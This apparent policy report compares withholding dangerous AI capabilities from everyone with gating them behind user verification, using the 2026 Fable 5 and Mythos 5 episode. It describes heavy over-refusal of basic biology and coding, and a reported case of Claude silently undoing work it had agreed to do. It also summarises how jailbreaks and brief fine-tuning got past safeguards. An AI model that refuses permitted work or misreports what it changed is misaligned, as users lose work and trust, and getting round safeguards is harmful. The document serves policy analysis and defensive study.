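# Withholding Dangerous AI Capabilities from Everyone or Screening Who May Use Them

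## The choice between withholding and screening

Some AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who maintains the code and the intruder who wants to break in. A developer or government worried about such a capability has two broad options. It can withhold the capability from every ordinary user, whatever their purpose, or it can gate the capability by denying it by default and unlocking it for users who pass a check.

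### The order of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict access to two AI models by nationality, and within hours this led to withholding. Anthropic, a US AI company, had released the two models, both versions of one underlying model, on June 9. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with heavy safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for organisations that defend important software. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg (2026) printed its operative sentence, which required a licence before any export or transfer of either model "to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, because it covered "deemed exports", the term in US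 export law for releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, although Americans could in principle have gone on using them. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), its account of the episode, Anthropic explained that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. R Street, a US think tank, pointed out that users sign up with an email address and a form that does not ask for nationality, that a commercial VPN disguises their location, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that controls of this kind exempt lawful permanent residents, so a proper check would have had to establish immigration status as well as nationality, for a product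 that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

The trigger was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found one for Fable 5, and the government learned of it. The two sides disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that it made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

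Over the next two weeks Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

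So the bypass, as Amazon reported it, gave nobody an ability they could not get elsewhere. It is less clear whether the same technique, pushed further, could have unlocked the skills that set Mythos apart. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of them, but it ran those tests itself. It also says that government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

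Lutnick's stated concern went beyond one jailbreak. According to Reuters, he wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's spread. S&P Global (2026) reported that he also said the order had gone through no interagency review because a letter of this type did not need one. The order's legal basis was new. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the industry had relied on three advisory opinions, issued between 2009 and 2014, for the view that remote access to cloud software is not an export. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

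Access came back in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). This restored the model to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline for a few more days. That order makes sense only if knowing the user counts for more than filtering the request. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 under a similar arrangement, also on June 26. At the government's request, it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to officials, according to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

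Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to tell the government of any malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters.

The main change to Fable 5 itself was a new classifier, a smaller automated system that decides whether a request or an answer falls in a blocked category, such as requests to chain several software exploits together. Anthropic trained it to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report and says it blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. When it does, the user gets a notice and the request goes to the less capable Opus 4.8, an arrangement called fallback.

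Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also produces more false positives during ordinary coding, though it gives no rate. A false positive is a legitimate request or user that a safeguard blocks, such as a programmer's routine debugging question that ends up with Opus. A false negative is a harmful request or user that gets through, such as a request for an exploit worded so oddly that the classifier misses it. At launch, Anthropic had already chosen to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

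The only figure from the launch comes from Fortune (2026), which reported early Anthropic data showing that at least 95 percent of Fable sessions ran without any fallback. Wrongful fallbacks therefore occurred in at most 5 percent of sessions. But this is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, and a security engineer may have been blocked many times a day. The figure also predates the new classifier and doesn't measure false negatives.

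Withholding is the strictest form of screening because it refuses everyone. From June 12 to July 1, nobody could misuse Fable 5 through Anthropic's service, but every legitimate user was a false positive, including people who wanted help with a spreadsheet. Markus Anderljung and Julian Hazell, two AI governance researchers, call this conflict the misuse-use tradeoff. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, they argue that restricting a capability almost always hinders some beneficial use, and that even fairly blunt restrictions can be justified when the possible harm is severe.

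### Screening the request, the user and the conduct

A gate can test three things: what someone asks for, who is asking, and how that person has behaved over time.

Request screening, the method Fable 5's classifiers use, classifies requests by their content. It is convenient because it requires no information about the user, so it works even on a stranger's first message. Its weakness is that misuse depends on intent, which the text of a request often doesn't reveal. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". By this definition, a fraudster who has a model write phishing emails is misusing it, but a careless programmer who crashes a server with AI-written code is not. The request "Find the vulnerabilities in this code" reads the same whether it comes from the code's owner or from a thief who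 has copied it.

Withholding a dangerous capability from everyone, like limiting it to approved users, usually depends on screening requests. If the capability is part of a general-purpose model that the developer wants to sell, the developer needs a way to recognise questions that call on it. At launch, Fable 5 used a classifier to pick out most biology and chemistry questions and pass them to a weaker model, whoever asked. A jailbreak can therefore defeat withholding in the same way that it defeats limits on who may use the capability, unless the developer withholds the whole model.

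User screening judges a person or organisation by identity, affiliation, record or stated purpose. The duty to establish who customers are before serving them is usually called know your customer, or KYC. The term comes from banking, where a bank asks for a passport before it opens an account. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that AI developers could check users against lists of known scammers or against the US Entity List, which names parties under American trade restrictions. Only users whom Anthropic had vetted could use Mythos 5.

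How well such a check works depends on the attribute chosen. The June order used nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. It would have admitted an American criminal, and it shut out British hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the safeguards. Vetting individual organisations is more precise, but it is slow, and anyone who steals a vetted user's password gets the same access.

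Conduct screening examines patterns of behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a model released in September, explains that this is needed because a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions and accounts, into a harmful whole. A month of requests might reveal a plan that no single request would. But a pattern takes time to form, and the harm may come first. Conduct screening also requires stored records. Anthropic made 30-day retention of customer data a condition of using Fable 5 and conceded that this caused real problems with its customers, some of whom want no data kept. Thirty days is still the default for its current restricted model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

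Companies combine the three because each covers some of what the others miss. In OpenAI's system for GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier scans each conversation for content about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It sends whatever it flags to a second, slower model trained to reason about safety rules, which sorts the answer into a category of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. This is request screening, but what the system blocks also depends on the user. It blocks the development of chained exploits for people outside OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity, while members can get narrowly defined help of this kind. OpenAI also further reviews any account that crosses a risk threshold, and may then monitor it more closely, invite the user to apply for trusted access, or ban the account. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI also makes the model itself refuse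 a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

The user's status can matter more than the wording of the request. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which is code that proves a flaw is real. It completed 92 percent with the access that OpenAI gives verified defenders. Those defenders need such code to decide which flaws to fix first, and OpenAI concedes that its ordinary filters can block legitimate defensive work.

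Anthropic has added another variant, in which users don't write the requests to the model themselves. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a fixed kind of result, such as a list of suggested patches. The customer benefits from the capability but cannot ask for an exploit. Some risk remains because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker, and Anthropic limits its own scanning product to code that the customer owns.

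Even in a layered system, refusing more dangerous requests means refusing more harmless ones. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra's safeguards with a set of biology questions, some of which it had marked for refusal. The safeguarded model let through 17.1 percent of the marked questions, down from 33.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but refused 4.7 percent of the harmless ones, up from 1 percent. SecureBio noted that the answers GPT-5.6 Sol gave to marked questions varied in how much risk they carried.

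A test set of this kind cannot show what share of the people a filter blocks in daily use are innocent, because that depends on the base rate, the share of all requests or users that are malicious. If ten requests in a million come from would-be attackers, the base rate is 0.001 percent, and almost all the requests blocked by a filter with a 4.7 percent false-positive rate will be legitimate.

Four older regimes have faced the same choice long enough for their mistakes to be on record: screening of DNA synthesis orders, export controls on cryptography, rules on chemical precursors, and firearms licensing. AI fits none of them exactly. A model supplies answers instead of goods, so there is no stock to count or site to inspect. Anyone who holds a copy of its parameters can also run it without the safeguards; in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, deleting a few lines of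 code disabled the safety filter. And because one model serves many purposes, a restriction aimed at hacking can also cut off tutoring and bookkeeping, as it did for Fable 5's users in June.

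## How an AI capability is withheld from all users

A developer can withhold a capability by keeping the whole model back, removing dangerous material from the training data, trying to erase what the model has learned, training the model to decline, or putting a filter in front of an unchanged model. Among the methods that act on the model's knowledge or behaviour, those listed earlier tend to be harder to reverse, both for an attacker and for a developer who wants to restore the capability for a user with a good reason to want it, such as a vaccine laboratory.

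### Keeping the model back

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first Mythos-class model, only to its Project Glasswing partners. The public had to wait two months to use a model of that class, until Fable 5 came out in June. The main worry was hacking, but the public went without the model's other skills as well. An early test of Fable 5 by the payments company Stripe gives some idea of what they missed. According to Anthropic, Stripe reported that the model finished in a day a change to a 50-million-line codebase that would have taken a team over two months by hand.

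An unreleased model still exists as a file of weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and someone can steal the file. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities this way, though the company did not think such states were making it a priority. Unless the file is stolen, only the developer can make the capability available again, by releasing the model. Anthropic considered holding Fable 5 back until its biology filters were more precise, but decided against it because all users would have had to wait weeks or months longer, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

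### Leaving material out of the training data

A developer can try to prevent a language model from learning about a subject by leaving that subject out of its training text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They used unfiltered text for one model and removed suspect documents before training the others.

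Their filter had two stages. The first flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model had extracted from 24,453 biology documents. This flagged 8.42 percent of the documents in the main training set. A small classifier then determined which flagged documents to remove, so that an ordinary article mentioning pathogens could stay in. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as the training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document. The researchers chose to filter too much rather than too little, so they also removed a good deal of harmless biology.

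The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of dual-use biology, in which a model must rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new text. The models substantially resisted this through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of the material the filter had removed, more than ten times what earlier safeguards, added after training, had withstood.

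In biology, the claim that nothing else suffered is based only on high-school and college questions. The researchers left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with what they were trying to remove. Such a model would be much less useful to a virologist, though a schoolteacher would notice little difference.

A model trained on filtered data can also use the missing knowledge if a user supplies it. The filtered models performed well on 1,000 questions that came with the relevant scientific abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the abstract could simply read it, so the model adds little. That is a fair argument for a single fact, but it is less reassuring for a model that can search and combine hundreds of papers, which these small models could not do. The researchers also suggest that a developer could leave the knowledge out of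 a model and connect it to a restricted database only when a trusted user is asking. The capability would then be gated by user instead of withheld from everyone.

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, is a model that works on DNA sequences. Its developers left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. They found that the finished model handled such viruses poorly. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) partly reversed this by fine-tuning Evo 2 on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. The model became better at predicting viral sequences it had not been trained on. It also became slightly better than chance at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

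In *GeneBreaker*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left the model unaltered and used carefully chosen prompts. In the category of virus where this worked best, up to 60 percent of their attempts with the largest version produced sequences closely resembling known pathogens. These sequences would not necessarily work, and the originals are in public databases. Even so, the exclusion was less effective than the first checks suggested. It also makes the model less useful to legitimate users, such as vaccine designers, who study the same viruses.

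Filtering seems to remove less when the capability is hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the filter took away about a sixth of the improvement. A likely reason is that breaking into software draws on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove from a model it wants to sell to programmers. Facts about a particular biological virus are easier to isolate. Kimi K3.1 Pro is also an open-weight model, which means its parameters are public and anyone can run and alter it. Anyone who has the missing material can therefore try to restore the skill by training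 the model on it.

### Unlearning and refusal training

Retraining a large model without certain documents is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to erase knowledge from one that is already trained, which they call unlearning. One of the stronger methods, circuit breaking, trains the model so that its internal activity is disrupted when a dangerous topic comes up but stays the same for harmless topics.

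O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with their own filter. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two methods worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly better on multiple-choice questions. Unlike a filtered model, a model with circuit breaking struggled to answer even when given the abstract. But the suppressed knowledge quickly came back when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text with no dangerous content. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard without meaning to.

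Other unlearning methods have fared no better. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned a model on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous knowledge that one well-known method was meant to remove. The usual explanation is that such training suppresses an ability without removing it. Combining methods helps, and O'Brien and colleagues got their best results from filtering and circuit breaking together, but none of their models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the relevant text. Unlearning should last longer on a company's own servers, where outsiders can't alter the weights.

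In refusal training, the developer shows the model many examples of harmful requests and rewards it for declining. This teaches the model to refuse but isn't intended to remove its knowledge, and developers' own tests show that the ability to help remains. To measure how dangerous Mythos 5 might be, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version without this training, and two biology experts rated its help as equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist's.

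Anyone with access to fine-tuning can largely undo refusal training cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues undid the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Users without such access can look for a jailbreak. Refusal training does help legitimate users, because the model reads the whole request and can consider its context. A nurse who asks about a lethal dose to avoid giving one may well get an answer. But a poisoner can tell the same story, so developers of the most capable models add a separate system that is harder for users to deceive.

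### Blocking with classifiers

Anthropic calls its version of that system constitutional classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules for what is and isn't allowed, and a language model uses the rules to write many practice examples. A classifier trained on these examples then stops conversations that break the rules.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that its method cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. The method required about 24 percent more computation. In a public contest, four participants still got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on a range of forbidden questions. The successor system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026), needs less computation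 and is more precise, with a refusal rate of 0.05 percent of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on it, nobody obtained answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

Those low rates are for classifiers that cover a narrow set of weapons questions. Fable 5's classifiers apply the same approach to whole subjects, and the published tests of their resistance to attack mostly concern hacking. An outside partner tried single harmful requests with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Anthropic says Fable 5 complied with none of them. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for breaking a system, found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Within days of launch, the government had also learned of the narrower technique that led to the June suspension.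 Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the next version, released in September, reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

A classifier leaves the capability in the model, so a successful jailbreak restores access to it at full strength. The developer can also change what the classifier blocks at any time, or lift the block for chosen users, without retraining the main model. Fable 5's biology block shows how broad such a block can be and how quickly a developer can change it.

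### The Fable 5 biology block

Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. When Fable 5 came out on June 9, Anthropic blocked questions on almost all of biology. It explained that well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research that looks like ordinary science, and that the new model was much better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus doctors use to carry gene therapies into cells. They did this better than specialised protein models, and the same skill could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

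In another exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, worked on protecting a crop from an engineered disease. With Mythos 5's help, two of the three teams with general biologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. The same system card concludes that the model still fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but says this judgment is much less clear than it was for earlier models. The evidence supports caution about advanced research but has little bearing on schoolwork, which the block also caught.

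IT之家's *Anthropic最强AI模型Claude Fable 5拒绝回答基础生物问题* (2026) reports that journalists at The Verge tested the model with basic questions. It would not describe a cell membrane or mitochondria, or explain what causes hay fever or how asthma drugs work. It sometimes answered "What is DNA?" It answered more freely on chemistry and security, and briefly described the explosive TNT without saying how to make it. Opus 4.8, which took over the blocked questions, answered nearly all of them.

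The block affected scientists even on work that involved very little biology. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity from RNA data, and wanted to rewrite it in another programming language. Older Claude models had helped with several such conversions. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes writing a detailed plan for the job and submitting it to Fable 5, which immediately flagged it and offered to pass it to Opus 4.8. The task required skill in translating code, but the code dealt with genes. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check files, search results and anything else the model reads, as well as what the user types, and that after a switch the conversation stays with the weaker model until the user changes it back.

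In its launch post, Anthropic gives the figure of under 5 percent of sessions as an average across its classifiers for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. The company has published no separate figure for biology at launch.

Outside testers, whose questions lean towards science, saw far more fallbacks and refusals. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8 percent of the tasks in its general index. It also reports that Vals AI, another tester, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

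Users lost much less when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93 percent with this fallback and at 56 percent when every refusal counted as a failure. So most users lost little on questions with known answers. Researchers at the frontier lost more, because their work depends on the difference between the two models. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred the Mythos model's hypotheses in molecular biology about 80 percent of the time. Developers who built products on Fable 5 had to set up the fallback themselves, or their users got a refusal.

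Anthropic narrowed the block on August 7. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its own tests, this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help clinicians with more of their work. Most of the gain came from shrinking the safety margin. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no matching figure for harmful requests that slip through. People outside the company therefore can't tell whether the classifier got better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones or just blocks fewer of both.

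Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It explained that harmful and beneficial work can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. When Anthropic opened 10,000 free and discounted places for scientists, it kept biologists and chemists on its Opus models, apart from the first few participants in a separate access programme. Fable 5.1 launched with the same biology safeguards, and the company's help page still advises against using any Fable model, including the current 5.2, for professional biology. Researchers who pass a check through the Life Sciences Verification Program get more permissive safeguards.

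Anthropic's error rates leave out most blocks of legitimate biology requests. The company counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the classifier was never meant to catch it, and by that measure biology ranks among the categories with the lowest rates as of September 2026. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus doesn't count, because the classifier is meant to catch such questions whatever the researcher's purpose. If every blocked legitimate request counted, the rate for professional virologists would be very high. Anthropic also bills customers, including legitimate researchers, for biology requests that it blocks before any answer appears, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage.

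### Visible and undisclosed limits

A biologist whose question went to Opus received a notice, but Anthropic originally planned to give none to users who asked about building frontier language models. The first version of the Fable 5 system card described limits on these requests, which included designing AI chips or the infrastructure for large training runs. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the passage, which said that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less well. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote, or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected the limits to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

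A hidden limit can be harder to get round than a visible block, because users who receive a mediocre answer may never realise that they could try rewording the request. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms. But hiding a limit also makes mistakes harder to notice. A researcher who wrongly receives a weakened answer may not know to complain or use another model, as they could after a visible block. They may then use the answer in an experiment and blame the idea when the experiment fails. Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the 0.03 percent figure, since the people affected would not have known to report the problem.

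Criticism came immediately, some of it from people who usually side with the company. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, as saying the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is a pretext for monopoly. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible biology and security filters frustrating but consistent and within Anthropic's rights, and considered the hidden limits the damaging part. The day after launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 it had rewritten the system card, and requests affected by the hidden limits now went openly to an Opus model, like other filtered requests. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

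In late November, after the policy had ended, users again accused Claude of sabotaging AI research, and some shared screenshots of the old system card. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson, Edwin Wee Arbus, replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when it serves the model. Arbus added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills during training, including writing kernels, the low-level code that runs calculations on AI chips, and had left the model about as capable in those areas as Opus 5.5. This kind of limit doesn't block requests, so it triggers no notice, and users know of it only if the developer tells them. The exchange in which Arbus described the limit took place on X and later went offline.

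Some of the complaints may have been unrelated to deliberate limits. Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said that Claude had agreed to build a filter by race, then removed it without reporting the change. Arbus attributed such reports to "overcaution", in which the model too rigidly applies rules it has made for itself during a long task. If Kozloski's account is right, he was left with unfinished work that appeared complete, as a user under a hidden safeguard would be.

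## How AI companies verify users before unlocking a capability

Anthropic and OpenAI both relax their safeguards for verified security professionals and, on tighter terms, for biologists. Applicants have to prove who they are and describe their work, and both companies ask for more proof when the work is more dangerous.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic at first offered verified security professionals a single level of access. *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, has described three levels since October 6, 2026, which apply to the Mythos models and to recent Opus and Sonnet models. The programme is for people whose work Anthropic's classifiers keep interrupting, such as someone who has to check whether a flaw can be exploited. Programmers don't need it to review their own code or patch known flaws.

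| Tier | Work it is meant for | Who may apply | Approved users | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None set |

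Penetration testing means attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weak points. A red team is the group that plays the attacker.

Suppose a firm of five penetration testers wants to use Mythos 5.2 to write exploits. That is Red Team work, so the firm needs an enterprise or developer account. One of its administrators applies for the whole team, using an email address at the firm's own domain, and gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also shows a physical government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and describes what the team does and how it will use Claude.

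For Defense Access, the firm could stop there, apart from confirming some basic account security. Red Team Access requires evidence that the firm really does this work. An established firm can get by with one item in its own name, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm with nothing of that kind has to supply all of the following:

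- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A company's in-house red team must meet different requirements, showing that its employer has a serious security programme, for example through a recognised audit, and confirming that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

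The firm must also attest to its own security. At this tier, that includes background checks on staff, company-controlled devices, limits on outbound network traffic and a login method that resists phishing. Anthropic's developer console enforces some of the account settings, but Anthropic appears to rely on the firm's word for the background checks.

Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks but says they currently take longer because of high demand. Applicants that already qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait. Applications for Specialized Access take longer still, because Anthropic reviews each one in depth with the US government. Even an applicant that runs a power grid must show that it is authorised to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access.

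Approval at any tier covers only internal use, meaning work on the organisation's own systems or independent research within the rules of a bug bounty. Our firm needs a second approval to use the model for clients, which takes about a week. Our own staff must then operate the model and review the results, and the client receives only the finished report. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. These restrictions stop people from getting round the check by becoming customers of a firm that has passed it.

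The firm's administrators then turn the access on for a separate workspace. Each administrator counts towards the limit of 75 people, and if the firm exceeds it, all its workspaces lose the access until the firm is back within the limit. The firm can add people later without reapplying, but only from the team named in its application. Defense Access is looser, because on Anthropic's Team plan approval covers every user in the organisation, including those who do no security work.

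Some activity is off limits at every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
- damage to the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

The last item will mostly catch careless people, since a competent criminal won't state their intent. Anthropic also tells approved users to expect its safeguards to block some permitted work by mistake while it refines them.

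Members of the programme must normally let Anthropic retain their data and allow human review of conversations that its automated systems flag. Organisations already exempt from data retention for Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal use. According to its page on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic is building a system to run automated monitoring on records held in these customers' own storage. Until that system is ready, Anthropic will find it harder to spot a slow pattern of misuse at an exempt organisation than at our five-person firm.

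Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. An applicant it turns down keeps access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days. The short wait helps an honest firm that forgot a document, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest firm to try again with better paperwork.

### How OpenAI's programme differs

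OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company now runs as Daybreak. Its early members were mostly large institutions. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Cisco and CrowdStrike among the first to join in April. In August the company introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits.

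The August launch showed that users may gain little when a developer removes only the system-level filters. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with all its safeguards. With Blue access, which removed the system-level filters, it completed 2.0 percent, because its training still led it to refuse. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which was trained to refuse less and is available only through Red, completed 95.0 percent.

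In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. A red team might need this to show a client what an intruder could take, but a thief could use it to get into a victim's accounts. The Cyber model helped, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Blue access. In this test at least, whether a user got help depended almost entirely on getting into Red.

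That makes it dangerous to admit the wrong person, but withholding the capability from everyone would deprive defenders of a useful tool. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from websites. An attacker could have combined them to escape one of V8's protective barriers. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the flaws and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. SpecterOps, a security firm with early access, said the model needed less than a day for tasks on which older models had made no progress in several weeks. OpenAI chose that testimonial for its launch post, so it isn't neutral evidence, but the V8 case shows that defenders can use the capability to find flaws and get them fixed.

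OpenAI treats individuals more strictly than Anthropic does. Individuals can apply for OpenAI's Blue but not for Red. A freelance researcher with Blue can get fewer refusals on older models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI has not extended this to its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, where the standard safeguards still apply. At Anthropic, the same researcher could apply for Defense Access and use Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's most restricted security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval on top of Red, and organisations can reach it only from approved network addresses.

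The companies also judge applicants differently. OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, risk and intended use, as well as their "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", so an honest applicant who poses no risk could still lose out to one who protects more people. OpenAI bars members from using the access for customers and directs firms that want to do so to a separate partner programme. The reduced refusals are off by default, so approved users must switch them on.

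OpenAI's most distinctive requirement is a physical security key for individual members. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* describes two checks. First, to connect a real person to the account, an outside company called Persona checks a government ID, and OpenAI considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. The security key then protects each login. It holds a secret code that never leaves the key, so an attacker who tricks the user into typing a password still can't get in.

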